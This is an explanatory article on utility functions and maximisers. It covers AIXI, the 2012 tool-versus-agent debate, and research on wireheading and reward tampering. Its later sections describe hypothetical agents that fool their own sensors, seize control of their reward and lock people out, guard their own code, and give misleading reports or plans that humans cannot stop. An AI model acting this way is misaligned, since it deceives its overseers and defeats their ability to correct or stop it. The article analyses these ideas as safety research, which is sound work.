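# Formal utility functions for real-world quantities, and the danger of maximising them

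## What a utility function is and how a machine maximises one

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome and so ranks them. A maximiser is a system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Engineers routinely build narrow maximisers, such as route planners that search for the shortest journey and chess programs that search for a winning move. In both cases, the programmer can define success in a few lines of code. It is much harder to write a function that measures something in the world, such as the number of paperclips or the amount of diamond that exists. Since at least 2012, writers on AI risk have disagreed about how much of the danger of a powerful maximiser depends on someone first writing such a function.

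The word "expected" is there because an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as a weighted average over the possible outcomes o:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and $P_A(o)$ is its probability if the agent chooses A. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes the umbrella.

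If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the maximiser leaves it at home. Under uncertainty, the choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as on their order. Doubling every utility or adding 5 to each has no effect on the choice, as explained in the entry *utility function* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. Anyone who writes a utility function for paperclips therefore has to rank two million above one million and also decide what risk of ending up with none is worth taking for the second million.

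The formula does not restrict what the outcomes are or which of them score well. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines an expected utility maximiser as an agent that always follows a strategy with the highest available expected value of some function u, and adds that this definition is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

### A description of behaviour, or a part of a program

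People use the term "utility function" for two different things. An economist watching a shopper can often find a function that the shopper's choices maximise, without supposing that the shopper computes anything. Mathematical results called coherence theorems support this practice. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that such an agent need not have a utility function, since other descriptions, with other decision rules, fit its choices equally well. Several utility functions may also fit, and according to another copy of the entry *utility function*, the agent may not explicitly represent any of them.

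A fitted utility function can also match a system's behaviour without making any informative predictions about it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that any behaviour trivially maximises expected utility once the function applies to whole histories of actions. The function can assign 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else, which makes even a stone rolling down a hill a perfect maximiser. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gets a similar result from a function that assigns the same number to every outcome, since any behaviour maximises a constant.

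In the second sense, a utility function is a component of a program. A programmer writes it in advance, another part of the program calls it to score options, and anyone with the source code can read it. This is a specified utility function. The difficulty of measuring paperclips or diamond applies only to this kind, since fitting a function of the first kind to a stone doesn't require solving a hard problem.

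Reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, involves both senses. The designer writes an explicit reward function, which scores the agent's actions during training. The function that best describes the trained agent's behaviour may be different. *Math for AI safety* lists a theory that could predict this second function from the training process among the advances researchers would still like to see.

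### What a solver does

The part of an AI program that does the maximising is a solver: a program that finds the input at which a given mathematical function is highest or lowest. In a common arrangement the function has two stages,

$$f(x) = h(g(x)),$$

where x is a possible action, usually a list of numbers, g simulates what happens if the machine takes that action, and h scores the simulated result. For a self-driving car, x might be a path along the road, g a driving simulator, and h a total of risk, discomfort and travel time, for which the solver seeks the lowest value. Minimising and maximising are the same job with the sign reversed.

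A cannon makes a good small example. The shell leaves the barrel at 100 metres per second, there is no air, the ground is flat, and the target stands 800 metres away. The only thing to choose is the elevation of the barrel, θ. School physics supplies g, the distance at which the shell lands:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{v^2}{9.8}\,\sin 2\theta$$

Here v is the speed of the shell and 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. At 100 metres per second the fraction is about 1,020 metres, which is the gun's maximum range. We define h as the negative of the distance between the landing point and the 800-metre mark, so a perfect hit scores zero and every miss scores less. A person would find the angle for a perfect hit on paper by solving sin 2θ = 800/1,020, or about 0.784, which gives an elevation of about 25.8 degrees.

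A program that can't do algebra can find the angle by trial and error. The formula gives a range of 656 metres at 20 degrees and 884 at 30, so the answer lies between them. The range is 782 metres at 25 degrees and 804 at 26, and a few more trials narrow the gap as far as needed. Harder problems need more efficient searches, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. Ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ plans. Practical solvers start from promising guesses, improve them gradually and often stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall.

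The cannon has a second solution, at 64.2 degrees. On that path the shell climbs more than four times as high and stays in the air for about 18 seconds instead of 9. A gunner might well care about these differences, but h contains no term for time or height, so both elevations score zero, and which one the search finds depends on where it began.

Suppose next that a headwind takes five per cent off the range. The shell lands at 760 metres, but f(25.8°) is still zero, the highest value possible, because the formula leaves out wind. Or suppose the map is wrong and the target stands at 850 metres. The shell lands where the calculation predicted, 50 metres short of the target. In both cases the solver correctly solved the equation it was given, and a solver a million times faster would have returned the same angle to more decimal places.

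### From solver to agent

Adding sensors, motors and a world model to the solver makes it an agent. The world model, which takes the place of g, is the agent's internal representation of its surroundings, and the agent uses it to predict the results of actions. The agent repeatedly makes an observation, updates the world model to fit, generates candidate plans, predicts the result of each plan with the model, scores the predictions with the utility function, and carries out the first step of the highest-scoring plan.

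The loop corrects for the wind. A camera records that the first shell fell at 760 metres, an updating rule multiplies every predicted range by 0.95, and the solver uses the new equation to return 27.8 degrees. The second shell lands at 800 metres. The loop can't correct for the wrong map, because the figure of 800 metres sits in h and the updating rule changes only g. More observation just makes the gun more accurate at hitting a spot where there is no target. The programmer could have h take the target's position from the camera instead, but then the definition of success would depend on whether the program can pick out the target in an image.

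In more general terms, the agent takes an action at each step of the loop and receives a percept, one item of sensor data, which includes any reward signal. The full sequence of actions and percepts up to some time is the interaction history. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) uses a framework in which the utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every finite history. The value of a history is its own utility plus the value of the best action available next, and the value of an action is the average value of the histories that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. A discount makes later utilities count for less, which keeps the total finite.

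The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the definition as a single line, which is easier to read as two. The first gives a weight w to each possible sequence of percepts e, given a sequence of actions a, where the subscript 1:m means "from the first cycle to the last, m":

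$$w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second uses these weights to choose the action for the present cycle, k:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

Each q is a program for a universal computer U and stands for one hypothesis about how the environment works. The sum in the first line covers every program that would produce exactly those percepts in response to those actions. Each program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where ℓ(q) is its length, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple hypotheses count for most. In the second line, the bracket adds up the rewards r, which arrive as part of the percepts, from the present cycle to the last. The alternating max and Σ signs stand for choosing the best action, averaging over the percepts that could follow, choosing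 the best action after each of those, and so on to the last cycle. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, and any program that the history contradicts drops out of the sum. No computer can run the calculation exactly. AIXI is only limit-computable, which means that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence and acknowledges a significant gap between it and present practice.

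AIXI receives its objective from outside, as a number attached to each percept, so a programmer does not have to write h. In Hutter's chess example, the number is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a more general utility function of the whole history, partly because work on alignment may call for a function that a user can specify. Their mathematics allows for such a function but does not specify what it should be.

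Even at this level of abstraction, the designer of a utility function has choices to make. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts for a while and then stop. If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, the function must assign a value to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step. If a history that ends earns nothing further, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, while always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. A large enough bonus for histories that end would make the risky policy better.

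### Where the function is easy to write

The utility function is part of the agent's definition, so it has to exist from the first step, before the agent has observed anything. According to Hibbard, how hard the function is to write depends on how much the designer knows about the environment at that point. He distinguishes three cases.

In the first case the designer knows the environment completely and programs the model in advance. Hibbard's example is chess. The rules define checkmate, and the programmer has already declared the variables that hold the pieces. A function that returns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss takes a few lines of code, and its meaning stays the same throughout the game. Maximising it is harder, because no machine can follow every possible game to its end. Chess programs therefore use estimates to score unfinished positions, but the rules still define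 exactly the final result they are estimating. The cannon example also fits this case, as long as the equation describes the whole environment.

At the other extreme, the designer knows nothing about the environment, and Hibbard holds that it is then impossible to define a utility function in terms of a model of the environment. He argues that rewards don't remove the need for such knowledge, even though the agent only has to add up the numbers it receives. A signal that accurately tells an agent what it should be doing is, in his view, already significant knowledge about the environment.

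The physical world falls in between. Designers know a good deal about it, but it is too complex and changeable for anyone to program a full model in advance, so the agent has to learn one. The learned model's variables do not yet exist when the programmer writes the function, and nobody can say beforehand which of them, if any, will correspond to a person or a paperclip. One of Hibbard's examples is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. It looks as short as the chess function, but the program also needs a procedure for finding the structures in its model that correspond to "John Smith" and "healthy". Hibbard would have the designer supply descriptions, images or recordings, which the program matches against the model once the agent has learned it. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist, and he accepts that the search may find no match.

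## The argument that real-world objectives are the dangerous step

Hibbard assumes there is an algorithm that can find John Smith and his health in a learned model. In May 2012, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, cited the lack of any such method as a reason to doubt how people on the site talked about AI risk. The argument is that if nobody can write a utility function about objects in the world, nobody can build a machine that maximises one, and engineers who want useful software have no need to try. The contributor was defending a distinction between two kinds of AI drawn in an essay published the same month.

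### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. As he understood the institute's case, within 20 to 100 years someone might build a machine far more intelligent than people. The machine would probably maximise a utility function, and people would be unable to stop it. The institute therefore wanted a theory of how to write a "Friendly" function, one reasonably in line with what humans want.

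Karnofsky thought that maximising even a carefully designed function would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for the function. The formal definition might fail to express what the programmers meant. It might express their meaning exactly and still lead to a catastrophe nobody had foreseen. Or the function might be sound but the world model wrong, and the error might be discovered only after the machine had made large changes to its surroundings. He admitted he had no tight argument for the 90 per cent. His underlying reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

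Karnofsky preferred programs that work like Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results of A and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can choose to build either one if they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, which Karnofsky believed was possible in most or all modern software.

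A tool in this sense still contains a solver, and Karnofsky accepted that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour. But he argued that the program as a whole is instructed to calculate and display, not to raise P in the world, so he saw no reason to expect the display to deceive anyone. If a better answer required more data, the tool could recommend collecting it and explain why, while treating D as fixed in the meantime.

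### The argument in six premises

The pseudonymous contributor thought the important difference lay in the function a program optimises, rather than in whether its last step is to carry out its plans. A self-driving car is an agent by Karnofsky's definition because it carries out its plans, but the function it minimises applies only to paths in a driving simulator. The utility functions discussed on LessWrong seemed different to the contributor. People described them in ordinary language as being about the real world, and they might have no formal definition. Implementing one might require a major breakthrough in the philosophy of mind.

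A comment on the same site gave the two ideas the labels "utility A" and "utility B". Utility B is the mathematical function inside a model-based agent, which takes in a description of the world and returns a number. Utility A is the function that economists use to predict people's behaviour, and the comment also used this label for the kind of goal that LessWrong's writers feared. That second use causes some confusion, since nobody has to install an economist's function in a machine. What the argument disputes is a specified utility function whose value depends on real objects. Put together, the post and the comment give the following premises:

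1. Existing maximisers work on mathematical functions.
2. Such a function refers to real things only through a reader's interpretation. Nothing in the formula connects a variable named "paperclips" to pieces of bent wire.
3. Maximising such a function hard enough leads an agent to tamper with the function's inputs, which is wireheading.
4. The feared paperclip maximiser would make actual paperclips, so it needs a function that does refer to the world.
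5. Nobody can write that function, and for an agent that is itself part of the world it may be logically impossible.
6. Useful AI does not need one, as route planners and self-driving cars show.

If all six hold, building a paperclip maximiser would require a step that engineers cannot take and have no practical reason to take.

The cannon example supports premise 2, since the figure of 800 metres stood for the target only because someone had read it off a map. A solver alone is not enough for premise 3, because a program that evaluates a fixed formula has no inputs to tamper with. Tampering becomes possible when the function depends on a sensor reading and some of the available actions affect that sensor, as in thought experiments with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own percepts.

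Premise 3 also fits poorly with the reassuring conclusion, because the comment that supplied it called this kind of tampering dangerous. If a factory's AI maximises the reading on a paperclip counter, it could take control of the counter and lock out everyone who might reset it. People could come to harm even though the function doesn't refer to actual paperclips. So premises 4 and 5 could both be true and rule out only one kind of dangerous machine. Premise 5 is also the least secure of the six, since the comment asserted a likely impossibility without proving it.

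### Asking for a cup of coffee

A later LessWrong post, *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, makes a fuller case for premise 5. It starts from a standard example, a superintelligent machine with the job of bringing someone coffee:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if you have coffee} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Writers on AI risk normally use this function to show how badly a simple goal can go wrong, since it gives no weight to anything except coffee. The post is about an earlier problem, which is how a programmer would give a machine even this foolish function, and it covers five possible routes.

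If the machine understands basic physics, the programmer could define "having coffee" by the positions and properties of atoms. A crude version might require the atoms of your body to be near a mixture with the composition of coffee, but standing beside a spilled cup would satisfy that. The programmer needs a definition without such an obvious loophole, and the post's author can't see how to begin writing one. The author compares this to image recognition, where nobody tries to define a cat as a formal property of pixels, and anyone who could do so would not need the AI.

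The machine could learn from feedback by trying things, perhaps asking permission first, and having a person tell it after each attempt whether they now have coffee. The post sets this approach aside because it doesn't involve specifying a utility function in advance. The usual worries about how such training might go wrong still apply.

A programmer could teach the machine English and then ask it for coffee. This assumes that the machine can turn an English sentence into a formal function and is motivated to do so. The programmer would first have to install a function that returns 1 when the machine correctly formalises people's requests and maximises the resulting functions, which looks much harder to write than the coffee function.

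The programmer could give the machine the request in a formal system that it can already manipulate. This doesn't solve the problem of motivation, and it requires a formal predicate for "I have coffee", which the programmer lacked at the start.

A person could, in principle, decide to maximise the coffee function ruthlessly, which seems to prove that such a system can exist. The post answers that the person must either formalise the function, which leads back to the original problem, or rely on an intuitive sense of what having coffee means, in which case they are not maximising a specified formal function.

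These objections differ in strength. The objection to the physical definition is that nobody knows how to start writing one, which is weaker than a proof that the task is impossible. The objections to the two language routes show that stating a goal in words or symbols isn't enough, but they leave open whether a machine could learn to interpret requests without a formal definition of interpretation. The answer about the human example is correct about specified functions, but it weakens premise 4, because someone who relies on intuition still gets the coffee and could pursue it with no regard for anyone else. Determined pursuit of a real object therefore doesn't require a formal definition of it. If training could give a machine a comparable sense of what coffee is, the machine could be dangerous without the function that, according to the argument, it needs.

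The post's conclusion is less comforting than the 2012 argument's. According to the post, much AI alignment research proves formal results about utility functions, for example that simple attempts to give a machine an off switch fail because the machine disables it. If nobody can install a formal utility function about the real world, these results do not apply to real machines. Making AI safe would then depend on how people train it and what "values" the training produces. The post makes an exception for goals inside formal systems, such as winning at Go or proving a mathematical conjecture, though it grants that a machine might turn all available matter into computer hardware to achieve one.

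### Unfinished work or an impossible task

One of the first people to reply to the coffee post agreed with its diagnosis, and argued that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in getting to the point where people can give an AI formally specified preferences about the real world. They pointed to ontology identification, the problem of keeping a goal attached to the same external facts when the agent's world model changes to describe the world in terms of different objects and properties. On this view, finding the missing definition is the research problem, so its absence is no reason to abandon the research.

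A commenter had said much the same to the pseudonymous contributor in 2012. The commenter thought a general intelligence would need a far more complex utility function than a driving robot, but not a different kind of function. The functions people discussed were vague because difficult work remained, and nobody was claiming to have done it. This is a fair answer to the charge that writers on AI risk were talking nonsense. But the commenter also conceded that the function did not exist, and gave no evidence that the work could be finished.

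Another reader of the coffee post questioned whether the machine needs to represent its goal at all. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, finds winning moves although it seems unlikely to have any idea what Go is. The reader suggested that a paperclip maximiser might likewise do things that people interpret as maximising paperclips. The post's author replied that the difficulty comes earlier, because nobody knows how to specify even a bad goal such as paperclips in the sense that formal proofs require, or how to install the goal afterwards. The reply supports the post's point about proofs, but it doesn't show that a system without a formally specified goal would be harmless.

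Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, conceded more of premise 5 than either of these replies did. In an exchange with Karnofsky about AIXI, he observed that it can be made to maximise any function of its sense data but not a quality of the external universe, because the programmer has no idea what the parts of its hypotheses represent. He proposed a much easier version of the task, which he said was also unsolved. The universe is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, as in the mathematical Game of Life. An agent with unlimited computing power has the goal of making gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The agent must be free to describe its universe in any terms, yet still behave as if it were maximising gliders rather than a sensor reading.

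Yudkowsky read Hutter's equations as implying that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. AIXI maximises only its rewards, so it fits premises 1 to 3 but has no function about the world of the kind that premise 4 requires. If Yudkowsky was right, an agent can be catastrophic even if nobody has solved the problem of reference. The pseudonymous contributor's side could reply that nobody can run AIXI in practice, but the argument would then be about the strength of the solver rather than the type of function.

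### Whether a tool avoids the problem

Yudkowsky's main reply to Karnofsky was that a tool needs much of the same machinery as an agent. In a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, Karnofsky had described a tool as a short program that constructs a utility function from the user's request, uses stored data to predict the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky identified four components that Karnofsky had named without explaining how they work: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without checking every possible plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

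The first component is the coffee problem again. A program that looks for the cheapest way to cure a disease has to score predicted outcomes by whether the patient is cured, and it needs that score whether it prints the plan or carries it out. Google Maps avoids this problem because its engineers decided in advance what counts as a good route and what data represents the roads. Its success is evidence that a tool answering a narrow question can do without a general definition of real-world success, but it is little evidence about whether a tool that accepts any request can.

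Requiring a program to explain its plans raises further problems. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of move sequences. Requiring plans to be understandable also means defining understanding. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient believes it and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

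Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, extended this objection to large plans. A harmful plan would probably be a list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or running some code, so people would depend on the tool's summary to know what they were choosing. If the tool scores summaries by whether people in the future would agree that the summaries were good, a plan to rewire people's minds until they agreed would score well. Armstrong concluded that the criteria for a good summary take the place of the Friendly utility function. People also could not simply inspect several summaries and choose the best, because they would not know what plans the summaries described.

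The force of these examples depends on what the program scores. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, noticed that the prediction step could mean either of two things. In symbols, with E for the expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[P \mid \text{people carry out } a]$$

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; E[P \mid \text{the program outputs } r]$$

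Suppose P measures the sturdiness of a bridge. With the upper formula, the program looks for the design that would give the sturdiest bridge if engineers built it, and reports that design. The score does not depend on how the report affects the engineers. With the lower formula, the report is itself an action to be scored, so a misleading report can score higher than an honest one if it leads to a sturdier bridge. Karnofsky's description fits the upper formula, while the fatal medical advice requires the lower one. Several of Armstrong's readers defended tools on these grounds.

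The distinction does not answer another of Armstrong's examples. If a plan begins with killing particular people one after another, those carrying it out will see what is happening and stop. A program that predicts this will give the plan a low score, so its highest-scoring plans will tend to be ones that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. This can happen under the upper formula too, if the world model includes people who may give up halfway. It requires only that P omit something people care about and that the search be good enough to find plans that exploit the omission, not that the program try to deceive anyone.

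Other respondents doubted that people would keep AI as a tool. Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that anyone with the technology for a general tool would also have the technology for a general agent, and that people already wanted automatic cars, trading algorithms and autopilots. Yudkowsky added that most software acts without asking permission, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car applies stability control. Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He thought a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness too, so the remedy was security against such people. The demand for agents counts against Karnofsky's hope more than against the six premises, under which the self-driving car is already an agent that works without a function about the real world.

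### Three claims that can come apart

The 2012 argument joins three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody had written the function, even for gliders. The argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody will be able to write it, and the coffee post supports this only by showing that five familiar approaches leave out the difficult part. A workable way to choose what the function takes as input, and to keep its meaning fixed as the agent learns, would refute the stronger claim for simple objects such as diamonds, even if the function still couldn't be written for health and happiness.

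The claim that the danger depends on such a function is harder to defend. It holds only if a powerful maximiser of a reward signal, a sensor reading or a purely mathematical goal would do no comparable harm. If Yudkowsky's reading of AIXI is right, AIXI is a counterexample. The example of the ruthless coffee drinker also suggests that a system could pursue a real object without a written definition of it.

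Route planners in 2012 plainly worked without a utility function for real-world quantities, and Karnofsky took their success as a sign of what to expect from more general software. Google Maps works from limited inputs and does not think as its users do, yet it makes useful predictions about real roads and presents them in a form that people can check. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison would hold for more general software. He cited the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and made recommendations that were hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of finding out why it made them. Neither of them had a general-purpose system to examine. Such a system could lack a written utility function and still acquire, through training, a persistent tendency to bring about some state of the world.

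## Choosing what the function reads: sensor data or a model of the world

A program can't directly read the number of paperclips in a factory. It has sensor data and, if it has learned from that data, a world model in which some variables may stand for the factory and its contents. The designer has to decide whether the utility function will score the sensor data or the world model. Sensor data looks like the simpler choice, because the designer knows its format before the program runs.

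### Functions of the sensor record

Suppose a camera hangs over the tray where finished paperclips land, and an image program turns each picture into a count. The designer could define the utility of an interaction history h as the latest count n divided by the tray's capacity N:

$$u(h) = \frac{n}{N}$$

Every symbol stands for a number inside the computer, and a paperclip is defined only as whatever the image program counts as one. The programmer can therefore write the function exactly before the agent has observed anything.

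Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI accepts this function and a very wide range of others. The main condition is continuity. Write ω for an infinite history and $\omega_{1:n}$ for its first n steps. The function u is continuous if, for every ω,

$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega' \sqsupseteq \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega' \sqsupseteq \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega')$$

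where ω′ ranges over all the histories that begin with those n steps. The infimum and supremum are the lower and upper limits of the scores still possible after n steps. Continuity means that the gap between them closes as the history goes on.

Without this condition, an agent may have no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, and nothing if it never acts. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Acting one step later would always earn more, so no policy is optimal, and an agent that always waited would earn nothing. Continuity fails at the history in which the agent waits forever, because that history scores 0 even though a score close to 1 is still possible after any number of waiting steps.

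A discount solves the problem. If each step that passes also multiplies the score by 0.9, the best time to act is step 4, for a score of about 0.49. Without a discount, the same problem could arise in the factory. An agent scored on its final stock of paperclips might always be able to increase that stock by spending one more day building machines, in which case it would expand the factory every day and never make a paperclip.

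Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous, but that policy need not produce any paperclips. If two situations give the agent the same percepts in response to the same actions, any function of the history gives them the same score. The camera might send the same picture whether the tray is full or it is empty and a photograph of a full tray is under the lens. A second camera or a weighing scale would make the sensors harder to fool, but the score would still depend only on their readings.

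For a weak agent, sensor readings may be good enough, since making paperclips may be the only way it can find to raise the count. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that receives 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward all the time.

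### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out when an agent would do this. They divided the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. Observations from the inner environment pass through the box before reaching the agent, and each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box to run. At the start, the box leaves the observations unchanged.

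Consider an agent whose utility is a reward between 0 and 1, delivered as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. The average value per step is then

$$V_{\text{use}} \ge P \cdot 1 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{leave}} \le P\,r + (1-P)\cdot 1$$

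The bound on the left assumes that the agent gets nothing if the box turns out not to exist. The bound on the right gives it the full reward in any world without a box. Both assumptions make the box look worse than it probably is. Even so, the agent will use it once P is greater than Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the agent uses the box once it is about 83 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.5, 67 per cent is enough.

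The threshold falls much further under less pessimistic assumptions. Suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead, and honest work earns 0.8 a step whether or not there is a box. A failed attempt loses the agent one step's reward and shows that there is no box. Honest work then earns 80 in total. Trying the box earns 100 if it exists and 79.2 if it doesn't, so the agent should try it once P exceeds about 4 per cent.

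Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for three other agents. The first has a goal defined in terms of observations, such as a camera image of a cup of coffee in someone's hand, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If it can fake the necessary observations in 3 steps but needs 10 to produce them honestly, it will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷ (less than 1 per cent). The second scores points for predicting its next observation, so it fills its own input with an easily predicted sequence. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, does not use the box constantly. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more hypotheses about the world, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from data it has written itself. Ring and Orseau called these results statements backed by arguments, rather than theorems, though Hibbard noted that the arguments hold however the agent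 calculates its probabilities.

Hibbard described the delusion box as, in a sense, a formal version of wireheading. The term comes from an experiment in which rats neglected to eat so they could keep activating a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

The agent's reward log would show a perfect score, so an observer would need a separate measurement, such as a count of the paperclips in the tray, to discover the failure. The reward maximiser can still plan and respond to events, because it has to overwrite only the reward and the rest of its data stays accurate. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world and might look like machines that had stopped responding.

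Ring and Orseau then made the agent's own code part of the environment, so that events could change it. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement was a "simpleton" program that set the box's output to 0. An optimal reward maximiser receives 1 at every step as long as its code survives, and 0 once the simpleton replaces it. Its utility function is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only task is to preserve its code. The machine would stop making paperclips but keep protecting its program, although nobody had given it survival as a goal.

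### What a reward is evidence of

Designers may mean a reward to communicate a goal. Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning can't produce an agent that pursues that goal instead of the reward, however intelligent the agent is. In the real world, reinforcement learning can define only agents that maximise expected reward, which is not what people want. Dewey proposed a value learner instead, an agent that is uncertain which of several utility functions is right. It has rules for changing the weight it gives each function as its interaction history grows (*Value learners and wireheading*, LessWrong discussion).

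An agent that learns about its goal from percepts still has to work out what the percepts refer to. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analysed an idealised agent of this kind and concluded that it could never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. Suppose the paperclip factory sends its agent a reward that has always matched the number of clips in the tray. All the data so far fit both the hypothesis that the goal is to have clips in the tray and the hypothesis that the goal is for a high number to arrive at the agent's reward input.

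The agent could test these hypotheses by putting a photograph of a full tray under the camera. The reward would go up, as the second hypothesis predicts. The designers might protest that this reward was a mistake, but the agent would receive the protest as another observation, equally ambiguous. No observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was what satisfied the designers. An agent that takes this possibility seriously therefore has a reason to seize control of the reward.

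The argument rests on six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its rewards.
2. It understands what it would gain and lose by finding out more, and acts accordingly.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis the designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap, whichever of them is true.
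5. With a wide enough range of actions, it is possible to take control of the reward.
6. If people try to stop it and it is possible to beat them, an advanced agent probably will.

The first four give the agent a motive to intervene, and the last two make it likely to succeed. Even after taking control, the agent could lose the reward later, so it could use any resources that made this less likely. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An observer might have little warning, because the agent would produce paperclips as usual until it ran its test.

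The argument's first assumption is that an agent able to model the source of its reward will do so, but it might not. Designers might also find a way to build in the bias that the third assumption rules out. A more basic objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all, which Cohen discussed in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A training algorithm uses rewards to adjust a network, but the finished network may never form plans about reward. The analysis applies to an agent that reasons explicitly about its goal and plans to achieve it, so how far it applies to a trained network depends on how far the network does this.

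Another objection is that a wireheading agent might be too limited to threaten anyone. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Singularity Institute, left reward maximisers out of its discussion of advanced AI partly for this reason. Such an agent may take over its own reward, but it does not model itself, so it may be unable to protect or improve its hardware. This fairly describes AIXI, whose mathematics places the agent outside its environment, but not Ring and Orseau's later agents, whose code is part of the environment they predict.

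If the six assumptions hold, they strengthen Yudkowsky's AIXI counterexample to the 2012 argument, because the programmer has specified only a number that arrives at an input, not a real-world quantity. The result depends on a powerful planner with a wide range of actions, so it gives no reason to think a route planner is dangerous.
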